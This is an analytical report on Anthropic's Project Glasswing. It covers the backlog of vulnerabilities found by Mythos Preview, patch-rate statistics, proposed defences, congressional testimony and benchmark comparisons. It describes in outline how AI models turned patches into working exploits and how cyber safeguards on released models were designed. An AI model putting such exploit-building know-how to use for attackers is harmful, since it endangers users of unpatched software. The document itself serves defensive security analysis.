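A backlog grows whenever flaws are reported faster than maintainers fix them, even if maintainers are working faster than ever. But its size on a single day is not enough to tell whether it is growing. Suppose that Anthropic reports 50 flaws a week and maintainers take 12 weeks to fix each one, just inside the 90-day deadline. After the first 12 weeks, the backlog will hold steady at 600. Anthropic began its search in February, so its backlog grew from nothing to 1,282 in about three months, but any new programme of this kind would have built up a backlog at first.

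Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, calculates how much faster discovery can become before the queue keeps growing. The limit is the number of flaws a team can fix each week divided by the number of genuine flaws it used to receive each week. A team that received 10 and could fix 40 can handle a fourfold increase. The Glasswing partners who were finding bugs more than ten times as fast would have needed the capacity to fix more than ten times as many flaws as they used to receive, if the new rate continued and the same share of findings were worth fixing.

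Faghani's model also helps explain when an "interim" period would end. Searching reduces a program's stock of undiscovered flaws, while new code adds to it. Faster discovery first uncovers many old flaws, but once those run low, people can find new flaws only as fast as developers introduce them. The backlog of unpatched flaws can then shrink if maintainers fix flaws faster than developers create them. Anthropic's long-term optimism therefore depends on its prediction that developers will catch mistakes before release, for which it gave no data in May.

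### Why a two-week average does not mean that maintainers are keeping up

Anthropic also wrote that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. This average leaves out the 455 reported flaws still waiting for a patch, because a flaw's repair time is known only once it has been repaired.

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic reports ten flaws on the same day. Maintainers patch three of them, after 7, 14 and 21 days, and have not touched the other seven after two months. The average time to patch is 14 days for those three, and it would be the same if a hundred flaws were waiting instead of seven. Maintainers may well fix the easy flaws first, in which case the average makes the whole set look easier to fix than it is.

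The published figures suggest that something like this had happened. If nearly every serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, maintainers would have patched most of those reported before 8 May, and nearly all of the 455 still open would have been reported after that date. Anthropic did not give the dates of its reports, so it may have reported an unusually large number of flaws in those last two weeks. It also did not say whether the two weeks for a patch began with the discovery, the report to the maintainer or the start of work on the patch.

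Etcibasi and colleagues similarly object to average patch times because an average doesn't show how the backlog changes over time. They instead use the dates on which each flaw entered and left the backlog. From these dates alone, they estimated how many people were available for repairs with 91% to 96% accuracy in open-source projects and at a large logistics company. Outsiders could try the same with the flaws Anthropic found if the company published all the dates. Mosk, who studied repair times across many vendors, gives the same warning about his own figures because they cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed.

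### Three explanations for 75 patches

Anthropic offered three reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the 530 flaws, and only one of them supports its warning.

One explanation for the low number of patches was that the 90-day disclosure window had barely begun, so many more should soon arrive. This is plausible. In June, VulnCheck, the security firm that published Garrity's analysis of the disclosure ledger, counted 10 unrevealed findings that had passed the deadline and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. That suggests most of the 1,596 reported findings were less than about six weeks old on 22 May. But if maintainers were using the time they had, a healthy system would also produce a low count, so the count is not evidence of a shortage.

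Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to use Claude to look for the fix. It knew of 75 patched flaws, and only 65 of them had advisories. Any patches it missed would make the true backlog smaller than 1,282, which would weaken the warning.

The remaining reason was that Mythos Preview was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", even though Anthropic was reporting flaws fairly slowly. The warning depends on this explanation. The evidence for it in May was what maintainers had told Anthropic, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 281 projects it had contacted were struggling. It also acknowledged that some of the overload came from the many poor AI-generated reports that other people were submitting, which would have burdened maintainers even without Mythos Preview.

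All three reasons can be true at once, and the May figures are not enough to determine how much each contributed. Later figures are more useful for this, because a shortage of patches caused only by counting early should disappear once the deadlines have passed. By 2 November the dashboard counted 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, a larger share than in May but still only 12%.

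### From a backlog to a danger

A growing backlog would not by itself put anyone in more danger, because a program with a flaw that only Anthropic knows about runs the same code as it did before Anthropic looked. The argument also needs the premise that attackers will get hold of these flaws before users are protected from them.

Faghani's model assumes that a flaw becomes dangerous when defenders find it. A computer's own exposure comes only from flaws that defenders have discovered and not yet fixed, and the time an attacker needs to build an exploit is counted from that discovery. How much these flaws help an attack spread also depends on a number that most organisations cannot observe. At Faghani's chosen value, one unrepaired flaw makes a computer's susceptibility 42% of the maximum, while at the lowest value tested it is 5%. The simulations are useful for showing how a queue behaves,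 but their finding that a backlog increases risk largely follows from these assumptions.

A secret flaw could become more dangerous if attackers found it independently, somebody leaked it, or a patch revealed it.

AI appears to have raised the chance of independent discovery, which Rescorla called p. According to Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. This is good evidence that people with similar tools find the same bugs. It is weaker evidence about the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, because finding some of them may require a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and because it comes from people who reported what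 they found. Still, even a low rate of independent discovery would matter with so many flaws. If attackers found a hypothetical 1% of the 1,282 flaws in a month, they would have about 13 serious, unpatched flaws.

Attackers could have found those 13 flaws whether or not Anthropic had searched. In this case the danger comes from the spread of capable models, and the backlog means that users went without protection they could have had. The premises about similar models and weak safeguards are important to the argument because, without them, Anthropic has little reason to think that attackers will find the same flaws soon.

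The search for flaws itself creates the danger of a leak. A stolen list of confirmed flaws, with instructions for reproducing them, would save an attacker most of the work that Mythos Preview and the outside firms had done. The public ledger should not help an attacker, since it hides the details of open findings, but Anthropic, six security firms and the maintainers of 281 projects all held parts of the full information. In May Anthropic also began to let partners share their own findings outside the programme, as The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes. Sharing helps more defenders prepare, but it also creates more places from which the findings can leak. Anthropic did not discuss this risk in the May report.

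The best evidence concerns flaws that have already been patched. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the 18 Firefox patches and asked it to work out the flaws from them. It triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight in roughly 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, whereas Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the release containing the fix. They repeated the test on 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is not public. The model triggered 18 and turned eight into attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

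Xiao and colleagues' results are narrower than their claim that one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in a single afternoon. The model failed to build an exploit for more than half of the flaws in each test. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone and did not have to get through the browser's other defences, while the Windows exploits required an attacker who already had an account on the machine. The experiment still shows that an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit before most users have installed it, as Anthropic's premises about delays and cheap exploits imply.

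If maintainers had cleared the backlog by patching all 1,282 flaws in June, they would therefore have ended the danger of independent discovery for users who update quickly, but increased the danger for those who do not.

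## What Anthropic proposed in the report

Anthropic intended most of its 22 May proposals to shorten one of the delays between finding a flaw and installing its patch. The two exceptions are basic security controls, which limit what an attacker can do while a flaw is unpatched, and withholding Mythos-class models (those about as capable as Mythos Preview), which was meant to slow attackers down. The advice to developers and defenders fills only two bullet points, but Anthropic had given much more detail on 10 April in a guide for security teams.

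### Checking findings and writing patches

For companies, the main offer was Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's own code for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes how it works. The customer chooses the code, and Claude reads it, following data from one file to another instead of looking only for known patterns. The tool then re-examines each finding before reporting it, which should reduce false alarms. Each reported finding includes a description of the flaw, a severity grade, a confidence rating, steps to reproduce the problem and instructions for a patch, which a person still has to review.

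In the three weeks after the launch, customers used the tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to who owns the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can give it to its own engineers, without contacting outside maintainers, agreeing on a publication date or waiting for a volunteer to have time. If the software runs only on the company's servers, the company can also install the patch itself. Several early customers scanned their code and applied a patch in a single sitting, a process that had previously taken days of back-and-forth between security staff and engineers.

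This is plausible, but the two counts are poor evidence for it. Anthropic did not publish how many flaws Claude Security had found, how serious the 2,100 patched flaws were or how many customers had patched them. Those 2,100 would be about half of the total if the tool had found 4,000 flaws, but only 5% if it had found 40,000, slightly less than the 6% that maintainers patched. Customers could also fix the easiest flaws first.

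Anthropic also offered qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. These were skills (reusable instructions for the model), a harness that runs the model through a search and sorts the results, and a threat-model builder. A threat model records which parts of a system an attacker can reach and which inputs its owners trust. Without one, an AI model may report a crash as a vulnerability even though only trusted administrators can edit the configuration file that causes it.

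Mistakes of this kind waste a lot of checking. *Using LLMs to secure source code*, which Anthropic published five days after the report, describes one team with a false-positive rate of 40%, even though its findings were reproducible and the test attacks worked. The developers had dismissed the findings because they did not fit the project's threat model. Another team's security chief said the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". A third team found that 90% of findings were exploitable where the threat model was well defined. These are anecdotes from unnamed teams, but they show a cause of slow triage that a better bug-finder would not remove.

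Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) is a public version of the harness that Anthropic does not maintain. One AI agent has to make the program crash three times out of three with the same input. A separate agent, given only that input, repeats the crash on a clean copy, and others remove duplicates and write the report. Each proposed patch must then build, stop the original attack, pass the program's existing tests, and withstand a fresh agent's attempt to get around it. Even with these checks, Anthropic describes automated triage and patching as "still open issues". Many partners named them as their current bottlenecks, and an open-source project will not always accept a patch that has passed these checks.

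Cisco, one of the Glasswing partners, published the design of its own system as the Foundry Security Spec. According to Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*, the spec defines eight core roles for AI agents and about 130 requirements, but a team has to build the scanner itself. The spec defines when a search is finished, based on how much code the agents have covered and whether further searching is worth the cost. When the agents confirm a flaw that the existing detection rules missed, they record the gap so that a new rule can fill it. AI coding assistants can load the same rules to avoid the same mistake in new code. If that works, new code would contain fewer flaws, which Anthropic's long-term optimism depends on.

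### Support for maintainers

Anthropic was less specific about how it would help volunteer maintainers. It announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that funds security audits and places experts in open-source projects. The partnership is meant to help maintainers process and triage bug reports, but Anthropic did not state a budget or how many projects it would cover. Maintainers could also apply for access to Anthropic's models through a programme called Claude for Open Source. Anthropic promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future.

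Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers now face an influx of genuine findings as well as poor AI-generated reports. Somebody has to repair the genuine flaws, whereas the obvious need used to be better filtering. curl's lead developer ended the project's paid bug bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. In a Linux Foundation announcement of $12.5 million in grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing, though he thought OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers with triage.

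The April guide also advises people who report flaws in other people's software to send a report only after a human has verified it, and to include a working reproduction and a patch that they would accept if they were the maintainer. By 22 May Anthropic had itself sent maintainers 1,129 unvetted findings, about 70% of all its reports. The maintainers had asked for them, but they then had to do the checking themselves, although they had the least time for it.

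### Releasing and installing the patch

Anthropic asked developers to shorten their patch cycles. If engineers finish patches at random times, a finished patch waits an average of 14 days for release when a vendor publishes every four weeks, and three and a half days when it publishes weekly. The wait is especially dangerous for open-source software, because attackers can often read the repaired code before users can install it, as happened with Firefox.

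As evidence that patches were already reaching users faster, Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. That number doesn't show how long any patch took. Anthropic also said that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This is more relevant, but Anthropic gave no figures to support it.

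Anthropic also said developers should make updates as easy as possible to install and, where feasible, be more persistent with people who run versions with known flaws, but it did not explain how. Changing a default setting probably achieves more than sending reminders. From May 2026, for example, Microsoft turned on "hotpatch" updates by default for eligible devices that organisations manage through its Intune service, according to NHS Digital. A hotpatch takes effect without a restart, which Windows might otherwise not force until day 11. Neither default settings nor reminders help with a router until its maker passes the patch on.

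Anthropic proposed that network defenders, who run an organisation's systems, spend less time testing and deploying patches. Its April guide sets a target of 24 hours for internet-facing applications once an exploit is available, and days for other flaws. In 2024 the NCSC suggested five days for internet-facing services and a week for operating systems and applications, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. Anthropic's target is stricter but harder to apply, because defenders may not know when attackers have built an exploit.

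Anthropic recommends first patching the flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US cyber agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It then recommends patching every CVE that scores above a chosen threshold on EPSS, a system that estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. This makes a long queue manageable, but forecasts of exploitation may become less reliable as exploits become easier to develop. Microsoft's ratings, though a different system from EPSS, were a poor guide to which Windows flaws Mythos Preview could trigger.

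The April guide recommends that people without a security team turn on automatic updates for every program that offers them, which Anthropic considers the most effective single step.

### Limiting an attack before a patch exists

To protect systems before a flaw is patched, Anthropic pointed defenders to established controls from the US standards agency NIST and the NCSC, including hardened default settings, multi-factor authentication and comprehensive logs.

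Suppose a company runs a server that converts customers' documents to PDF. Anyone on the internet can reach it, and the conversion software has an unpatched flaw that lets a specially made file run commands on the server. An attacker wants the customer database, which is on another machine.

Hardening means switching off whatever a system does not need and restricting the rest. For example, an attacker might try to exploit a flaw in a program that converts files on a company's server. If the flaw is in the code for an old file format that the company has switched off, the attack fails. Otherwise the attacker takes over the program but cannot alter the rest of the server, because the account that runs the program does not have permission to do so.

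The attacker then finds an administrator's password in a forgotten script and tries it on the database's login page. Multi-factor authentication blocks the attempt because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, which the attacker doesn't have. It could not have stopped the original break-in, because the exploit didn't go through a login.

The attacker might also try to connect to the database directly. Anthropic recommends in its April guide that each service accept connections only from the programs that need it, and the PDF converter doesn't need the database. The logs record the failed login and the converter's unusual attempts to reach another machine, but a person or an automated system has to notice these entries and disconnect the server. Once the flaw is public, the company can also check the logs for signs that someone used it.

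The controls keep a break-in from spreading but do not remove the flaw. Even if every control works, the attacker can read customers' uploaded documents until the company disconnects the server.

Anthropic expects AI to weaken some controls more than others. Limits on repeated attempts, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message work partly by making an attack tedious, and an AI system can get through tedious steps with little effort. Physical keys and having no network connection between systems should hold up better. The AI Security Institute also recommended updates, access controls, secure configuration and logging after it found that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly defended systems. Its tests, which had no active defenders, support that advice only indirectly.

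### Withholding the model

Cheng and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's greatest concern in internal tests of Mythos Preview was that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one. In May, Anthropic said it would release Mythos-class models to the public only after developing much stronger safeguards.

Anthropic was testing such safeguards on Opus 4.7. It had tried to reduce the model's cyber skills during training, and the released version blocked requests that looked like high-risk security work, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Legitimate researchers often need to make the same requests as attackers, for example when they build an exploit to check that a flaw is real. The Cyber Verification Program allowed approved professionals to work without some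 of the blocks. Since October it has had three levels of access, and individual maintainers can apply for the lowest. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, nobody needs approval to review code or patch known flaws, so the programme mainly helps with searching for flaws, checking that they are real and attack testing.

Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. A volunteer outside Glasswing had to write patches with a weaker model than the one that had found the flaws. Anthropic also could not control how long the benefit of withholding a model would last, since it expected other companies to have similar models within a year.

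Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said the necessary safeguards had still not been developed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, it withheld the model's cyber skills by sending cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), an Anthropic product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", which meant that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. The following week, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access to both.

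### Objections to the package

Anthropic conceded in the report that its advice to developers and defenders "is not new". An organisation that has put off updates for years is unlikely to change because an AI company repeats what the NCSC has already told it. The best argument for repeating the advice is that AI makes it more valuable. If attackers can build an exploit within hours of seeing a patch, a five-day delay in installing it is more dangerous than it was in 2024. I think this justifies the advice but doesn't solve the problem of getting people to follow it.

 

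Vendors still save money by postponing repairs, and Anthropic proposed nothing that would change this except safer default settings, which protect people who never read the advice.

A more awkward objection is that several of the tools produce findings as well as fixes, and that Anthropic earns money from them. At launch only Enterprise customers could use Claude Security, and the free harness needs a paid model to run. Anthropic's sales page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* advertises automated patching by saying that findings "now arrive faster than teams can fix them". Techzine observed in May that Anthropic was not waiting for the backlog to clear before releasing stronger products. Anthropic's April commitments also included far more money for model credits than for donations.

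In Anthropic's defence, the flaws exist whether or not anyone scans for them, and a company that scans its own code adds to its own queue instead of a volunteer's. The NCSC, which does not sell AI models, had also warned of a surge in flaws. But Anthropic's harness documentation reports that teams tend to go on to scan their key open-source dependencies, and those findings go to the maintainers. Anthropic seems to have recognised the imbalance, because on 2 June it said that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a later version of the product that marks a flaw as fixed only once the repair has shipped, which is a better measure of progress than the number of findings.

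Faster patching also leaves less time for testing, and a faulty update can stop a system from working. In its 2024 guidance, the NCSC told organisations to test updates and consider installing them in phases. In May 2026 it advised updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Using AI to write patches faster does not remove this difficulty. The SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance argued in a briefing, quoted by NSS Labs, that the burden on defenders grows because of the "inherent limitations of patching".

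Anthropic's April guide recommended automating updates only where the risk of an outage is acceptable, and using automated tests to gain confidence in the rest. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the system. As an invented example, suppose five more days of testing would lower the chance of a $200,000 outage from 2% to 0.5%, an expected saving of $3,000, and a successful attack would cost $2 million. If an internet-facing server has a 0.05% chance of such an attack each day, waiting five days has an expected cost of $5,000, and the company should patch sooner. If an internal machine has a 0.01% chance, waiting costs $1,000, and the company should finish testing. This is why a single deadline for every system would be a mistake, and why cheaper exploits favour shorter testing.

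| Proposal | Delay addressed | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter patch cycles | A finished patch waiting for the next release | Time to write the patch and to install it |
| Easier updates and more pressure on users | Release to installation | Devices whose makers pass patches on late or never |
| Faster testing and deployment by network defenders | Release to installation within organisations | Flaws without a patch; the risk of faulty updates |
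| Hardened settings, multi-factor authentication, logging | None; they limit damage while a flaw is open | The flaw itself and data on the machine under attack |
| Claude Security | Checking and patching a company's own code | Volunteer projects; human review of each patch |
| Harness, skills, threat-model builder, Foundry Security Spec | Checking, removing duplicates and ranking | Final judgement of severity; maintainers' acceptance of patches |
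| Cyber Verification Program | Checking whether a flaw is exploitable | Releasing and installing patches |
| Alpha-Omega and Claude for Open Source | Maintainers' triage | Volunteers' limited time to review and release fixes |
| Withholding Mythos-class models | None; it gives defenders more time before attackers have similar tools | Comparable models from other developers |

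## How security commentators received the warning, May to September 2026

Hardly anyone who wrote about Anthropic's report disputed that flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. Commentators argued mostly about whether outsiders could trust the report's figures, and whether Mythos Preview was really better than models anyone could buy. Over the summer, a smaller dispute arose about the apocalyptic names people were giving the surge in discovered flaws.

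### Coverage that accepted the warning

The first press accounts largely repeated the warning as Anthropic had put it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, published on the website Security Affairs two days after the report, Paganini (2026) called the gap between discovery and repair "a structural problem". Paganini argued that AI had widened an old gap, because one model could now find a thousand serious flaws while vendors still took weeks or months to patch. Help Net Security and The Decoder said much the same, and both explained that most of the details were private because flaws are usually kept secret for 90 days.

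This agreement is weak confirmation, because all three articles relied almost entirely on Anthropic's post. The Decoder wrote that outside reviews backed up the numbers, but the reviewers it cited, the AI Security Institute and the security firm XBOW, had tested how well the model could attack systems. Neither had counted the partners' flaws or checked that they were real.

Some of the commentary also contained mistakes. Paganini wrote that the search of open-source projects took place within a single month, but Anthropic had begun it in February, so his account makes the model look about three times as fast as it was. He also wrote that 1,726 of the 6,202 findings rated high or critical had turned out to be real. The 1,726 figure covers findings of every severity, and checkers had confirmed 1,587 of those rated high or critical.

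### What the 97 patches were

A more misleading idea was that vendors and maintainers had patched only 97 of 10,000 flaws. Readers could easily get this impression from Paganini's article, which gives the 10,000 in its headline and then says that Glasswing's findings had led to 97 patches. Anthropic added to the confusion by crediting the 10,000 to itself and its partners in one paragraph and to the partners alone in another.

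The two numbers come from different searches. The 10,000 are high- or critical-severity flaws that partners found in the software they build and maintain. The 97 are the patched flaws among 1,596, of any severity, that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers. Anthropic published no total for the partners' patches, but the partners had fixed more than 97 flaws, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 in Firefox 150.

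### The June hearing in Congress

On 4 June, a subcommittee of the US House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Two of the four witnesses gave warnings similar to Anthropic's, but only one relied on the company's data.

Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, did not mention Anthropic in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026). She drew on what Google had seen attackers do. Criminals had used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw and build an exploit for it, which they planned to use on a large scale. Google and the vendor released a patch first. Joyce warned that attackers might have the initiative "in the short term" and wrote of a difficult "transition period", a phrase closer to The Decoder's wording than to Anthropic's.

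Joyce is therefore a partly independent source. Google was a Glasswing partner and sells its own security products, but her evidence did not come from Anthropic's search. Anthropic worried about the spread of models like Mythos Preview, but Joyce said that criminals did not need them, because a less powerful model with a well-built harness could already write exploits. She had only one confirmed case of an AI-built zero-day exploit, and inferred that attackers were already using others. If she was right, withholding the strongest models gives defenders less extra time than Anthropic hoped.

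Jack Cable, the head of the security firm Corridor, cited Anthropic's disclosure dashboard in written testimony filed alongside Joyce's. The dashboard showed that maintainers had fixed only 6% of more than 1,500 reported flaws by 22 May. It is right to compare fixed flaws with reported ones, but the figure comes from Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm the backlog. At the hearing, Cable called it "Anthropic's own data", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

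Cable concluded that the industry could not solve the problem by patching. The 6% figure cannot support so strong a conclusion, because most of the reports were only weeks old. His argument about new code is better. GitHub, the main site for hosting code, had reported 14 times as much code committed in 2026 as in 2025, and Corridor's internal data suggested that 13% of the changes made by AI coding agents contained vulnerabilities. Cable accepted that these agents write safer code per line than people do, but even if they made half as many mistakes per line, 14 times as much code would contain seven times as many flaws.

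This is a serious problem for Anthropic's long-term optimism, which depends on developers releasing fewer flaws. Cable thought it was solvable. Corridor's customers had cut vulnerabilities by 60% by giving their coding agents specific security instructions. A cut of that size would reduce the sevenfold increase in this example to just under threefold. Corridor sells this service, so its figures need outside checking.

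A third commentator, Chris Meserole, runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He cited the May report in a footnote, only to explain what Glasswing was. He thought the new models' hacking skills continued an old trend and should have surprised nobody. The AI Security Institute's measurements fit this view less well. In February, it estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Meserole was comparing the models with forecasts more than a year old, so the two claims may not conflict directly.

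If Mythos Preview was in line with the existing trend, other developers should match it soon, which leaves defenders less time. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trailed them by perhaps four to six.

### Schneier's doubts about the data

Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a short post on 8 June, that Mythos Preview was finding many flaws and that some were dangerous. But almost none had been patched, which he called "weird", and he thought there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

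The small number of patches is less strange than Schneier suggested. Anthropic had offered three explanations, none of which he discussed, and a rough calculation shows how much the disclosure window could explain. Suppose that maintainers spread their fixes evenly over the 90 days they are allowed, and that Anthropic had sent its reports at a steady rate over the six weeks before 22 May. The average report would then be 21 days old, and maintainers would have patched about 23% of the flaws:

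21 ÷ 90 ≈ 23%

Maintainers had actually patched 14% of the serious flaws and 6% of all those reported. On these assumptions, the short time available explains most of the missing patches but not all. It explains more if maintainers tend to leave the work until shortly before the deadline. VulnCheck's later audits are a better test because they followed flaws past their deadlines.

Schneier was half right about the secrecy. Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws in detail without helping attackers, but it could safely have published the dates of its reports, the number of projects that had asked it to slow down, and the time each completed patch had taken. Outsiders could then have judged whether maintainers lacked capacity or had not yet had enough time. The published data showed no sign of fabrication, but readers could not check whether Anthropic had chosen the most flattering numbers.

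Chris Drake, one of Schneier's readers, pointed out that if Anthropic had not released the data needed to judge Mythos, Schneier could not use that data to say in his post that it was no better than other models. The evidence for his claim had to come from outside tests.

### Ottenheimer's demand for fixed CVEs

Also on 8 June, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer published *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, a brief for company boards (Ottenheimer, 2026). He advised companies not to pay extra for Mythos, or reorganise their security around it, until someone had independently verified what it could do. He set a checkpoint of 6 July, about 90 days after the launch. Anthropic had promised a public report by then, and he wanted it to contain a verified list of CVEs with steps for reproducing them.

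The reasoning is sound for anyone buying a security tool. A customer can look up a fixed CVE, read the patch and rerun the attack on the old version, but has to take the seller's word for a count of findings. The seller here, Anthropic, had filed to go public a week earlier. Ottenheimer added that several companies trying out the model, including Google, Nvidia and Cisco, were also investors in Anthropic.

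A count of fixed CVEs cannot measure a backlog, because it leaves out every flaw still waiting for a patch. A company that found 10,000 flaws and saw 100 fixed would get the same score as one that found 100 and saw them all fixed. The count can also understate repairs, because one CVE number can cover many bugs. Ottenheimer checked Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws against its published advisories and reduced them to "roughly three", but Mozilla had grouped hundreds of bugs under three CVE numbers.

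He also made mistakes with Anthropic's figures. His headline comparison, 75 fixes out of 23,019 findings, repeated The Decoder's mismatch and made it worse, because the 75 cover only high- and critical-severity flaws. He wrote that people had checked just 8% of the findings, but they had checked 28% of the 6,202 rated high or critical, the only group to which Anthropic applied the results. He was right, though, that nobody had established that the 90.6% true-positive rate held for the rest.

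Ottenheimer also complained that Anthropic had published no reproduction steps with its launch post or its May report. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had released its technical analysis of the wolfSSL certificate flaw, but one example provides little evidence about thousands of other findings.

### Whether Mythos Preview was better than other models

Schneier had already argued on 13 May that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, relying on the AI Security Institute's tests of both models (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). When the institute published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April, Willison (2026) also called the two models comparable and noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that Mythos Preview had solved 68.6% of the hardest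 exercises and that the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had also completed a simulated 32-step attack across a network of about 20 machines.

That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. On the day of Schneier's post, it published results for a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it outperformed GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the Glasswing partners had the stronger version, so the institute's first results were no longer a good basis for Schneier's denial in June.

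In July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment is mainly about a Chinese model, but it includes scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on two cyber tests. The table lists these scores beside the other results.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Must the model find the weakness itself? |
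|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's hardest exercises (early Mythos version) | 68.6% | Within the margin of error | Yes, in a puzzle |
| AI Security Institute's second network simulation (newer version) | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 | Yes, in a simulated network |
| CAISI's hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% | Yes, in a puzzle |
| ExploitBench, run by CAISI | 57.2% | 40.7% | No |
| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | No |

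GPT-5.5's lead on CAISI's puzzles could be due to chance, because the gap is 4.9 percentage points and each score has a standard error of nearly three points. The 16.5-point gap on ExploitBench is much too large to be due to chance, because each of those scores has a standard error of 1.1 points.

ExploitBench awards up to 16 points per flaw for the stages of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. In CAISI's run, Mythos Preview averaged about 9.2 points per flaw and GPT-5.5 about 6.5. The benchmark's creators had reported a wider gap in May, 9.90 against 5.51, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits autonomously*. The article also noted that Mythos cost far more to run. For the May results, Anthropic had tested the Claude models itself and given the creators the transcripts to verify.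 CAISI ran the benchmark on its own, so its scores are better evidence that Anthropic had not overstated its model's abilities.

The size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on the setup. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that when the testers added automatic coaching, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage of the attack on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview also did slightly worse at the highest stages. All the flaws in *ExploitBench* are in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *ExploitGym*, which also covers the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, shows a smaller lead.

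This evidence does not quite refute Schneier, because he had written about *finding* flaws, and both exploit benchmarks start by telling the model about the flaw. Epoch AI could not find any public benchmark that measured discovery in source code and was still hard enough to separate the best models. Mosk overstates the evidence when he writes that independent evaluations put Mythos Preview well ahead in both finding and exploiting flaws. The evidence supports a clear lead in exploitation, but on discovery, neither Schneier's denial nor the claim he was denying had been proven.

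### Recognising a published flaw and finding it unaided

Ottenheimer also doubted that Mythos was special on more technical grounds, because other people had repeated some of its best-known discoveries with cheap models. The security company AISLE tested eight open-weight models on a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight detected it. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Another researcher found the same flaw with two open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card.

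Like the reproductions reported in April, these tests are easier than the original search. Anthropic had to choose a project, decide which parts of the code to examine, and separate real flaws from plausible false reports. Someone repeating the discovery knows which program to look at and what kind of flaw to expect, and can stop as soon as the model gives the right answer. Even if the tester tells the model none of this, the test still covers code known to contain a flaw.

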